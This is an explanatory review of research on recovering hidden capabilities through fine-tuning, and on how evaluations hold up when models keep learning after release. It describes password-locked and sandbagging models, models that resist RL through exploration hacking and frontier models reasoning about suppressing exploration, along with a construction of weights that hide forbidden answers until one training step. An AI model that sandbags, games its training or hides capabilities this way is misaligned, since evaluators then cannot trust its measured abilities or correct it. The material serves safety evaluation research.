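To find out how well fine-tuning recovers hidden ability, researchers need models whose hidden ability they can measure. Greenblatt and colleagues made some by training models with 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to restore the good answers without using the password. The score with the password shows how much there is to recover:

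share recovered = (score after training − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 10 per cent without the password, 50 per cent with it and 42 per cent after fine-tuning, then fine-tuning has recovered 80 per cent of the hidden ability.

On programming and competition mathematics, a single correct example was often enough to recover most of the capability, and 512 examples did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, took a few hundred examples. This is probably because a written-out solution contains far more to learn from than a single-letter answer and is harder to memorise.

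Training on problems from one subject in a test usually unlocked the other subjects too, even when each had its own password. But training on examples from a subject that the researchers had never locked helped little.

Elicitation did not always recover the locked models' full ability. When the task was to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, the models never reached the score they got with the password, probably because they could not imitate the reference explanations well. Training on examples written by a weaker model, Llama-7B, raised the locked models above Llama-7B's own level but often left them far below their true ability, however many examples they trained on. This is worrying for abilities beyond those of human experts, because nobody could write good examples of them.

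Reinforcement learning (RL), which needs only a way to score answers, worked on programming when the locked model still succeeded occasionally. It did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never found a solution. RL recovered nothing when the locked model wrote random tokens.

A password is an artificial way to hide an ability, and fine-tuning may only undo the earlier fine-tuning that hid it. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with tiny models that learned the password rule from the start of training. Fine-tuning unlocked these models too, but it took two to four times as much data. Abilities that a large model hides without being deliberately trained to could still be harder to reach.

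### The Elicitation Game and its sequels

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared fine-tuning with methods that need less computation, such as steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it runs but leaves its weights alone. They tested password-locked models, some of them strengthened with circuit-breaking, which also makes a model's internal activity differ when the password is absent. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that prompting and fine-tuning both recovered hidden ability in these tests and steering failed, but only fine-tuning worked on programming.

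Le and colleagues challenge the verdict on steering. Earlier attempts added a fixed push to the model's activity h. Theirs replaces one component of it:

h ← h − (h·v)v + t v

Here v is the direction that best separates locked from unlocked activity, and t is the component's value when the model answers honestly. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the value was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the value reached roughly 31, about 61 per cent of the way from locked to unlocked, and then rose sharply. Setting the value to zero recovered only 26 per cent of the hidden ability.

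Across eleven password-locked models, the method recovered 94 to 101 per cent on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning. Among models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it recovered 94 and 99 per cent in two Mistral models and 44 per cent in a Gemma model. It failed on circuit-broken models. It is also less useful to an assessor than it appears from these figures, because Le and colleagues used the password to measure what unlocked activity looked like.

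Niyigaba and colleagues tried several methods that don't use the password on the same two kinds of model. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs for the methods that involve training. "Base" models have not been trained to follow instructions.

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
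| Starting the model's answer for it | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Training a LoRA adapter | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Training only selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

The last row shows the paper's own method, which adjusts the parts of the network whose activity changes most when the model holds back. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than a good prompt on both password-locked models. It was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 17 points between runs on the base model.

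Niyigaba and colleagues apparently trained on only four examples, as in their main experiment, while multiple-choice questions had needed hundreds. This may explain why their result seems to contradict that of Greenblatt and colleagues. An assessor who gets a low score from one short training run has therefore learned little. It would be safer to make several runs, try prompting as well, and keep the highest score.

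### Can training expose a model that is sandbagging?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested this with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave some of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to make them look suspicious. A blue team then had to identify which models sandbagged.

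The blue team first worked for up to 160 hours without training the models and classified one of the five correctly. It was confident that only one model should be deployed, and that model was a sandbagger. In a second phase of up to 80 hours, the team could train each model on up to 16 correct examples from Claude Opus 4.1, and it classified two models correctly.

The training worked better than that result suggests. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored both sandbagging models to full performance. The blue team ran out of time, so the researchers confirmed this for one of the models only after the contest. Training on a different task didn't work, and neither did training against refusals.

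Models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved after the same training, which made sandbagging hard to identify. A jump in the score might mean that a model had been hiding its ability, or only that the task had been unclear to it. This distinction matters for investigating deception, but not for estimating what the model could do for a criminal, because the ability is there in both cases. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on examples of the test task as a precaution, whether or not they suspect sandbagging.

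### Models that resist the training

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuning on harder cases by making models that held back during RL itself. If a model consistently avoids good answers, RL has none to reward. Their most resistant coding model passed about 65 per cent of tests normally and 20 per cent when a cue led it to hold back. The lower figure barely changed throughout RL training.

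Supervised fine-tuning on good examples restored this model's performance in about 100 steps, and that of a model that concealed biological knowledge in 10. The coding examples came from a smaller model and were filtered for quality, so a weaker model can supply suitable examples if someone can identify its good answers. Jang and colleagues also examined frontier models that nobody had trained to resist. Some reasoned about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about their training. The researchers think these models lacked the inclination to act on such a plan more than the ability to form one.

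Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues went further in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (October 2026) and built a model to withstand short supervised fine-tuning too. The model was tasked with finding security flaws in code, and it withheld the hard ones. The table shows the percentage of hard flaws that each model reported.

| Model | Before training | After 64 steps on unrelated chat | After 2 steps on a weaker model's answers to the task |
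|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 71.2 | 32.0 | 23.5 |
| Password-locked | 0.7 | 31.4 | 61.4 |
| Built to resist | 0.0 | 3.3 | 7.8 |

Two training steps on the task restored most of the password-locked model's performance. The resistant model still hid nearly everything, although it named the hard flaws in its private reasoning about as often as the unmodified model did. With more chat training, it kept withholding flaws until somewhere between 384 and 512 steps, when the share of hard flaws it reported rose from at most 14 per cent to 40 per cent. Further training then made its output incoherent. Training on the task itself overcame its resistance much sooner.

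An assessor who had stopped at 64 steps would have concluded that this model could find almost no hard flaws. The same training more than halved the score of the unmodified model, which had no hidden ability to uncover, so fine-tuning can also cause the kind of low score it is meant to correct.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The best-documented use of fine-tuning before a real release concerns gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025. Anyone can download and retrain such a model, so attackers are not limited to the version OpenAI released. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to do what an attacker would do with technical skill, good RL software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

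The researchers trained one copy of the model only to stop refusing requests. They trained others to do as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity, using OpenAI's RL methods. They mainly compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below "High" capability in both areas. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. They also compared the biology results with those of three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

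Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused questions and partly because it had become more capable. On the questions the released version had refused, the fine-tuned version did better than human experts. It remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and scored below o3 on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

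Training made little difference in cybersecurity. On the hardest challenges, which required the model to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string, the small gain was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, which the company had already tried to correct in its ordinary training.

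OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either area. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

They also give reasons why a real attacker might do better. Their training sets were small and covered the subjects unevenly, the software they used around the model was simple, and they did not try to add knowledge through more pre-training. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models. A rival that matched the fine-tuned gpt-oss without fine-tuning was therefore at least as capable, but where gpt-oss scored higher, some of the difference may be due to the extra training.

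Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness of judging a release by how little it adds to existing models. A series of releases could reach a dangerous level in steps that each look small. The comparison can also go out of date quickly. Finke and colleagues cite an April 2026 Anthropic report in which Claude Mythos Preview surpassed all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws.

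Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the field has no standard procedure for fine-tuning tests, and that results depend on the training data, the settings and the type of attack. A model that withstands one attack can fail against another. Thousands of training steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so withstanding a given number of steps may offer little protection.

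### What developers and evaluators say they do

By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all planned to fine-tune models to elicit capabilities during their evaluations, according to Greenblatt and colleagues. Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude 3 on examples from an earlier version of Claude before testing its knowledge of weapons and its cybersecurity skills. Greenblatt and colleagues see a problem with this, because models trained to hide their abilities unless given a password often still performed well below their true ability after fine-tuning on a weaker model's examples.

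In 2026, Pacchiardi and colleagues described the usual practice as testing the checkpoint due for release along with fine-tuned versions and versions without safety training. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute recommend training on the test task, based on their contest with Anthropic and FAR.AI. METR, an independent evaluator, was among the outside groups that gave OpenAI feedback on the gpt-oss study.

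Fine-tuning is an accepted part of testing, but the term covers both training on four examples and spending a million dollars on reinforcement learning, so knowing that a model was fine-tuned doesn't show how hard the assessors tried to find what it could do. To judge a reported score, a reader would need to know how many examples the assessors used, who or what wrote them, how many runs they made, and whether the score was still rising when they stopped. Such tests are rare for open-weight models. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, with published adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release.

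### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning can also give a model an ability it didn't have, and the amount of training is the best clue to whether it did. One solved problem can't contain everything needed to solve hundreds of different ones, so when training on a single example raises a model's score a lot, the model must already have had most of the ability. After thousands of examples or a long RL run, a higher score may reflect new learning, though researchers disagree about whether RL on a model's own attempts adds much new ability.

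A control could help to show whether fine-tuning taught the model a new ability or elicited one it already had. If assessors give the same training to a weaker model that they know lacks the ability, and it improves just as much, the training probably taught the ability. The distinction matters less for an open-weight model, because an attacker can use fine-tuning to teach new abilities as well as to elicit existing ones.

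In either case, the score is a lower bound on what training could achieve:

score after one fine-tuning run ≤ best score that any method could reach on the same budget

Luck in the test can break this rule slightly, but poorly chosen examples or settings can only lower the left-hand side. Le and colleagues cite an argument by Che and colleagues that changing a model's weights or activity gives an upper-bound estimate of its ability. This is reasonable if the comparison is with prompting, since a fine-tuned score will usually be higher than any score a user could get by prompting the released model, but other training could raise the score further.

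Five months after OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss-120b, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the same model in TTT-Discover to write a graphics-processor program that beat the best human entry. OpenAI could not have included TTT-Discover in its study because nobody had published the method yet. The result doesn't undermine OpenAI's conclusions about biology or cybersecurity, which TTT-Discover did not test.

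### Could assessors let a model practise on the test itself?

None of these assessments used test-time training in the sense of letting a model practise on each test problem before scoring it on that problem. Taylor and colleagues came closest, by using a correct example from the test. OpenAI kept its final cybersecurity challenges out of training and did not report the trained model's scores on the easier sets it had practised on. Keeping test problems out of training is the right choice for measuring general skill, but an attacker with one particular target would be willing to let the model practise on it.

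The cost would be modest at the rates reported for public methods. Practising on all 78 hacking challenges in one of the auditing contest's tests would cost $39,000 at the estimated rate for TTT-Discover, about $500 a problem, or about $9,400 at the $120 a problem of the cheaper Guidance-TTT run. A million dollars would cover 2,000 problems at the higher rate. These figures are rough because a frontier model would cost more to train than gpt-oss-120b, and a hacking challenge can take many more tokens than the roughly 19,000 per attempt in the TTT-Discover estimate.

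How the test gives credit may matter more than how much money is spent. A hacking challenge gives credit only for finding the flag, so by the time RL has a success to reward, the model has already solved the challenge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75 per cent of their professional challenges at least once in 367 attempts, with no further training. TTT-Discover makes 512 attempts before it completes its first gradient step, so on most of those challenges repeated sampling would have found the flag before the weights changed. Further training would be more useful on challenges where every early attempt fails, if assessors could supply easier variants as AlphaProof does, and on tasks with partial scores, such as making a program run faster.

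## Can tests at release bound what a learning model will later do?

A test at release, with or without fine-tuning, can bound later learning only if the evaluator knows roughly what training the model will receive. If all users share one model, the operator can test each new version before anyone uses it instead of forecasting that training. This doesn't work for models that learn separately for each user or while they answer, and even with a shared model it catches only what the tests measure.

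### How test results go out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change as users accept or correct its suggestions. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware and has little ability to exploit security flaws. Over six months, it gets better at exploiting flaws by learning from security researchers who discuss them in their work. It also learns that people who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate reason, so it refuses less often. Neither finding still holds, although nobody has attacked CodeBot.

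The software that monitors a released model can also go out of date. Developers tune their filters, and the programs that read a model's reasoning, on the version they release. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that these monitors may miss new kinds of failure once the model has changed. Testing the live model more often carries a risk, because the model may learn from the tests how to pass them. Evaluators can avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off.

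*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, by Subramani and Arike, introduces a series of forum posts that examine which safety techniques will stop working as models learn during deployment. One post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, argues that safety work will lose its "last-mover advantage". At present, developers can do safety training last, so no later training will undo it. They can also remove dangerous material from the training data, but a model that keeps learning could pick it up from users. An attacker could supply the material one piece at a time, which is harder to catch than a whole dataset submitted for fine-tuning. The post considers these risks much worse if nothing limits how far the model can move from the version evaluators tested.

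### When retesting each version is enough

The Oxford essay concedes that today's leading models change in discrete steps, and that a test stays valid until the next step. This can hold even when steps are frequent. Cursor tests every Composer checkpoint before deploying it, so users always get a fixed model that has passed its tests. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes further safeguards: tests built from past failures, a trial of each new version on live traffic, and automatic rollback if the results are poor. The forum post predicts that companies will keep their freely learning models mostly in-house and release snapshots as often as they can test them thoroughly.

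| System | Can the operator test each version before use? |
|---|---|
| Shared model updated in steps | Yes, if the tests fit into the update cycle |
| Separate adapter for each user | In practice only a sample, once there are many users |
| Test-time training on a user's problem | Rarely, because the new weights exist only while the model works on that problem |
| Open-weight model retrained by others | No |

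Even with a shared model, time limits what the operator can test. The first phase of the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging contest could take as long as 32 of Composer's update cycles. Only automated tests can keep up. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes loss of certification as the main drawback of learning in deployment, ahead of computing time, because benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of weights.

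The tests also have to measure the right thing, and OpenAI's did not when it approved the flattering version of GPT-4o. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how their surroundings will respond to an action, warns that a successful update is no evidence that the model is still safe. It found little direct evidence on automatically recertifying such models when they update continually.

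To make small changes visible, *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of drift between consecutive versions:

D(t, t+1) = Pr[ g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x) ]

Here g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t produces for request x, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. If each new Composer checkpoint changed the outcome for 0.2 per cent of requests, a week of about 34 checkpoints could change it for up to 7 per cent. Some changes would probably cancel out, so only a comparison with the original release would show the net change. The measure misses changes in the content of an answer. If a model answers a question about a virus both before and after an update, its drift on that question is zero, even if the later answer is much more expert.

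### Models that differ only after training

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that evaluators can't show at release, from a model's answers alone, that it will stay safe through ordinary updates. Showing this would make retesting less urgent.

Bakman and colleagues' proof starts from a set of forbidden question-and-answer pairs, such as a question about making a bomb paired with working instructions. A model counts as aligned if it never produces a forbidden pair. It is robust to a batch of training data if it stays aligned after one gradient step of any size on that batch. The proof shows that a robust model can have a counterpart that answers every question identically before the step but gives a forbidden answer after it, so an evaluator could not tell the two apart beforehand, even with unlimited questions.

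This is possible because different weights can compute the same function yet respond differently to training. For example, two copies of the model f(x) = w₂w₁x both return x unchanged if one has weights of 1 and 1 and the other has w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. Each copy then takes one training step on the same example, in which the input 1 should give 1.1, with a step size of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. The first copy's weights both become 1.01, so it now multiplies its input by about 1.02. The second copy's weights become 10.001 and 0.2, so it now multiplies its input by about 2.

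In a larger network, the same trick replaces two neighbouring weight matrices W₁ and W₂ with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹. Their product, and so every current answer, stays the same. Someone who knows the coming batch can choose A so that one training step on that batch makes the network give a particular forbidden answer. The number of answers they can hide this way can grow in proportion to the layer's width.

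The proof covers one step of gradient descent on only the last two layers, with a squared-error loss, though Bakman and colleagues say it extends to other losses. The model must make some error on the batch, and the batch must have some relation to the forbidden question in the network's internal representation. The proof shows that fragile models can exist, but not that they are common. It also applies only to evaluators who see just the model's answers. An evaluator who has the weights can run the update on a copy and test the result.

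To see whether real language models could behave this way, the researchers made fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model to give good answers with its current weights, but bad answers with the weights that one step on 32 harmless Alpaca examples would produce. The table gives the percentage of safe responses to harmful requests before and after a single step on different harmless data. Dolly, like Alpaca, is a set of general instructions.

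| Model | Before | Same 32 examples | Other Alpaca examples | Dolly | GSM8K mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 97.5 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
| Fragile Llama | 95.4 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
| Ordinary Mistral | 85.2 | 80.9 | 85.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Fragile Mistral | 94.8 | 4.4 | 23.2 | 8.0 | 85.3 |

Honesty could also drop sharply. A Llama model made fragile in this way went from 54.9 to 6.2 per cent correct on trivia questions after one update step on the original examples. The method failed when the step size was ten times smaller, as the models either did badly before the update or did not change after it.

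The ordinary models changed little, so a single small step seems to pose little danger to a model that nobody has sabotaged. Bakman and colleagues leave open whether extreme fragility ever arises by itself. Milder fragility does, since a few hundred harmless examples can weaken an ordinary model's refusals. An evaluator who tries out an update before release could also be misled by the choice of data. A trial step on GSM8K (the mathematics column) would have made both fragile models look fairly safe, although a step on general instructions would have ruined them.

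### How long does a safety margin last?

Suppose evaluators consider a capability dangerous at a score of 60. The model scores 40 at release, and a fine-tuned copy scores 48, which leaves a margin of 12 points. If learning in use adds 2 points a month, the margin lasts six months. But a single successful training run that added 15 points would raise the score from 48 to 63 at once, so monthly tests might come too late.

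This calculation assumes that learning in use adds to the 8 points that fine-tuning found. If learning instead begins by drawing out the same hidden ability, the released model's score rises from 40 to 48 while the fine-tuned score stays the same. Drift then takes ten months to reach 60, and the 15-point run ends at 55. An operator cannot tell which case applies without retesting. If the test has a 4-point margin of error, the safe interval in the less favourable case, where the gains add, falls from six months to four.

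The rate of 2 points a month is invented, and there seems to be no measured rate to replace it. A search of preprints posted since December 2025 found no series of dangerous-capability scores from a deployed system whose weights kept changing. The search did not cover news reports or company websites, and developers may hold unpublished scores. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the existing benchmarks for failures in continual learning as narrow and isolated.

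### Drift and growth between releases

Capability also grows when a developer replaces one model with a better one, and researchers have measured how fast. METR tracks models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that these horizons double about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. At that rate, they grow 21 per cent a month and slightly more than triple in six months.

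A model on Composer's schedule would have to lengthen its time horizon by about 0.13 per cent every five hours to keep pace through live training alone. No practical test could detect such a small gain in one checkpoint. Cursor's published gain in surviving edits can't be converted into a time horizon.

New releases probably add more capability than live training for now, because most leading models don't learn between releases and the published gains from live training of software products are mostly small. But a new release usually comes with new tests, while drift between releases uses up a margin measured on an older version. Training on a single problem can also add capability faster than either within its narrow field, as AlphaProof's two to three days of practice on an Olympiad problem did.

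### What the fine-tuned test has to match

Testing a model after fine-tuning it covers later learning if the fine-tuning used similar data, a similar reward and at least as much compute as the later learning will. An operator can know some of these details before release.

Compute is the easiest to know, because the operator decides how many examples and gradient steps go into each update. But the trial has to match the total compute of all the updates. Fine-tuning for the length of one Composer cycle is weak evidence of what a model will do after a year with 1,750 of them. With an open-weight model, the developer has no control over how much compute others will use.

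The operator also writes the reward, but can't be sure what behaviour will earn it. Cursor knew the reward formula but did not expect Composer to avoid penalties by asking questions. If the reward depends on users' votes, it also changes as the users change.

The data the model will learn from are the hardest to predict. Logs show what people asked an earlier model, but people may use a better model differently, and attackers choose their requests to serve their own goals. With test-time training, the operator may not know what problem the model will train on until a user submits it.

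Assessors can estimate a bound by training a copy of the model directly on the dangerous skill, with good examples and more compute than the operator expects live training to use. Ordinary use is then unlikely to make the model better at that skill than the copy. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way, though an attacker with better data or methods could still produce a more capable model.

### Forecasting where a model will go

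Pacchiardi and colleagues propose trajectory-centred evaluation, which studies the paths a model might take as it learns. Before release, evaluators would put many copies through long periods of simulated use. Some copies would interact with typical users, some with attackers, and some would choose their own tasks. At intervals, the evaluators would pause learning and measure each copy's capabilities and propensities. They would then use the records from these runs to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed copy will change, based on its current state and the inputs it is about to receive.

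For a product with an adapter for each user, this could replace testing every version with estimating how often versions go wrong. If none of 300 simulated copies becomes dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, or 10,000 dangerous copies among a million users. The estimate holds only if the simulated users resemble the real ones.

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles that more simulation might not overcome. Learning could be chaotic, so that tiny differences between two copies grow rapidly. If a difference doubled with every update, it would be about a million times larger after 20 updates, and a forecast beyond that point would be useless. Learning could also have several attractors, which are states that a model settles into and rarely leaves. Even if every simulation ended in a harmless state, an unusual series of inputs could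 still lead the model to a harmful one. No number of good runs can rule out either problem, though a single bad run would show that it exists.

They suggest that developers design the learning process to be predictable. For example, an update rule could make similar copies grow more alike over time, or the system could pause or undo its learning when forecasts become unreliable. These remain proposals. Their one example of a working predictor, by Bigelow and colleagues, covers changes within a model's context window, not changes to its weights.

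### Limiting the weights instead

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests drift bounds, which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version evaluators tested, with automatic retesting if it moves too far. Staying within a short distance doesn't guarantee much by itself, because one small step ruined the fragile models.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) offers a stricter method. It gives each weight a lower and an upper limit, calculates the worst score that any combination of weights within those limits could produce, and looks for the widest limits that keep this score acceptable. Any training method can then compute an update, and the system moves each weight that falls outside its limits to the nearest permitted value. If a weight may vary from 0.78 to 0.83 and training would raise it to 0.90,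 it becomes 0.83. The guarantee holds whatever data the update used, so nobody has to predict what users will do.

A test at release covers only the property the evaluators chose, on the kind of input they sampled. With 1,000 test examples, they must also allow about 4 percentage points for sampling error to be 95 per cent confident in the result.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues obtained useful guarantees for small image classifiers and for programs that detect hate speech or judge the sentiment of reviews, but they did not demonstrate the method on a language model that writes its own answers. The calculation becomes more conservative as a network gets deeper and wider. In a deep enough network, the limits on the early layers can become so tight that those layers are effectively frozen.
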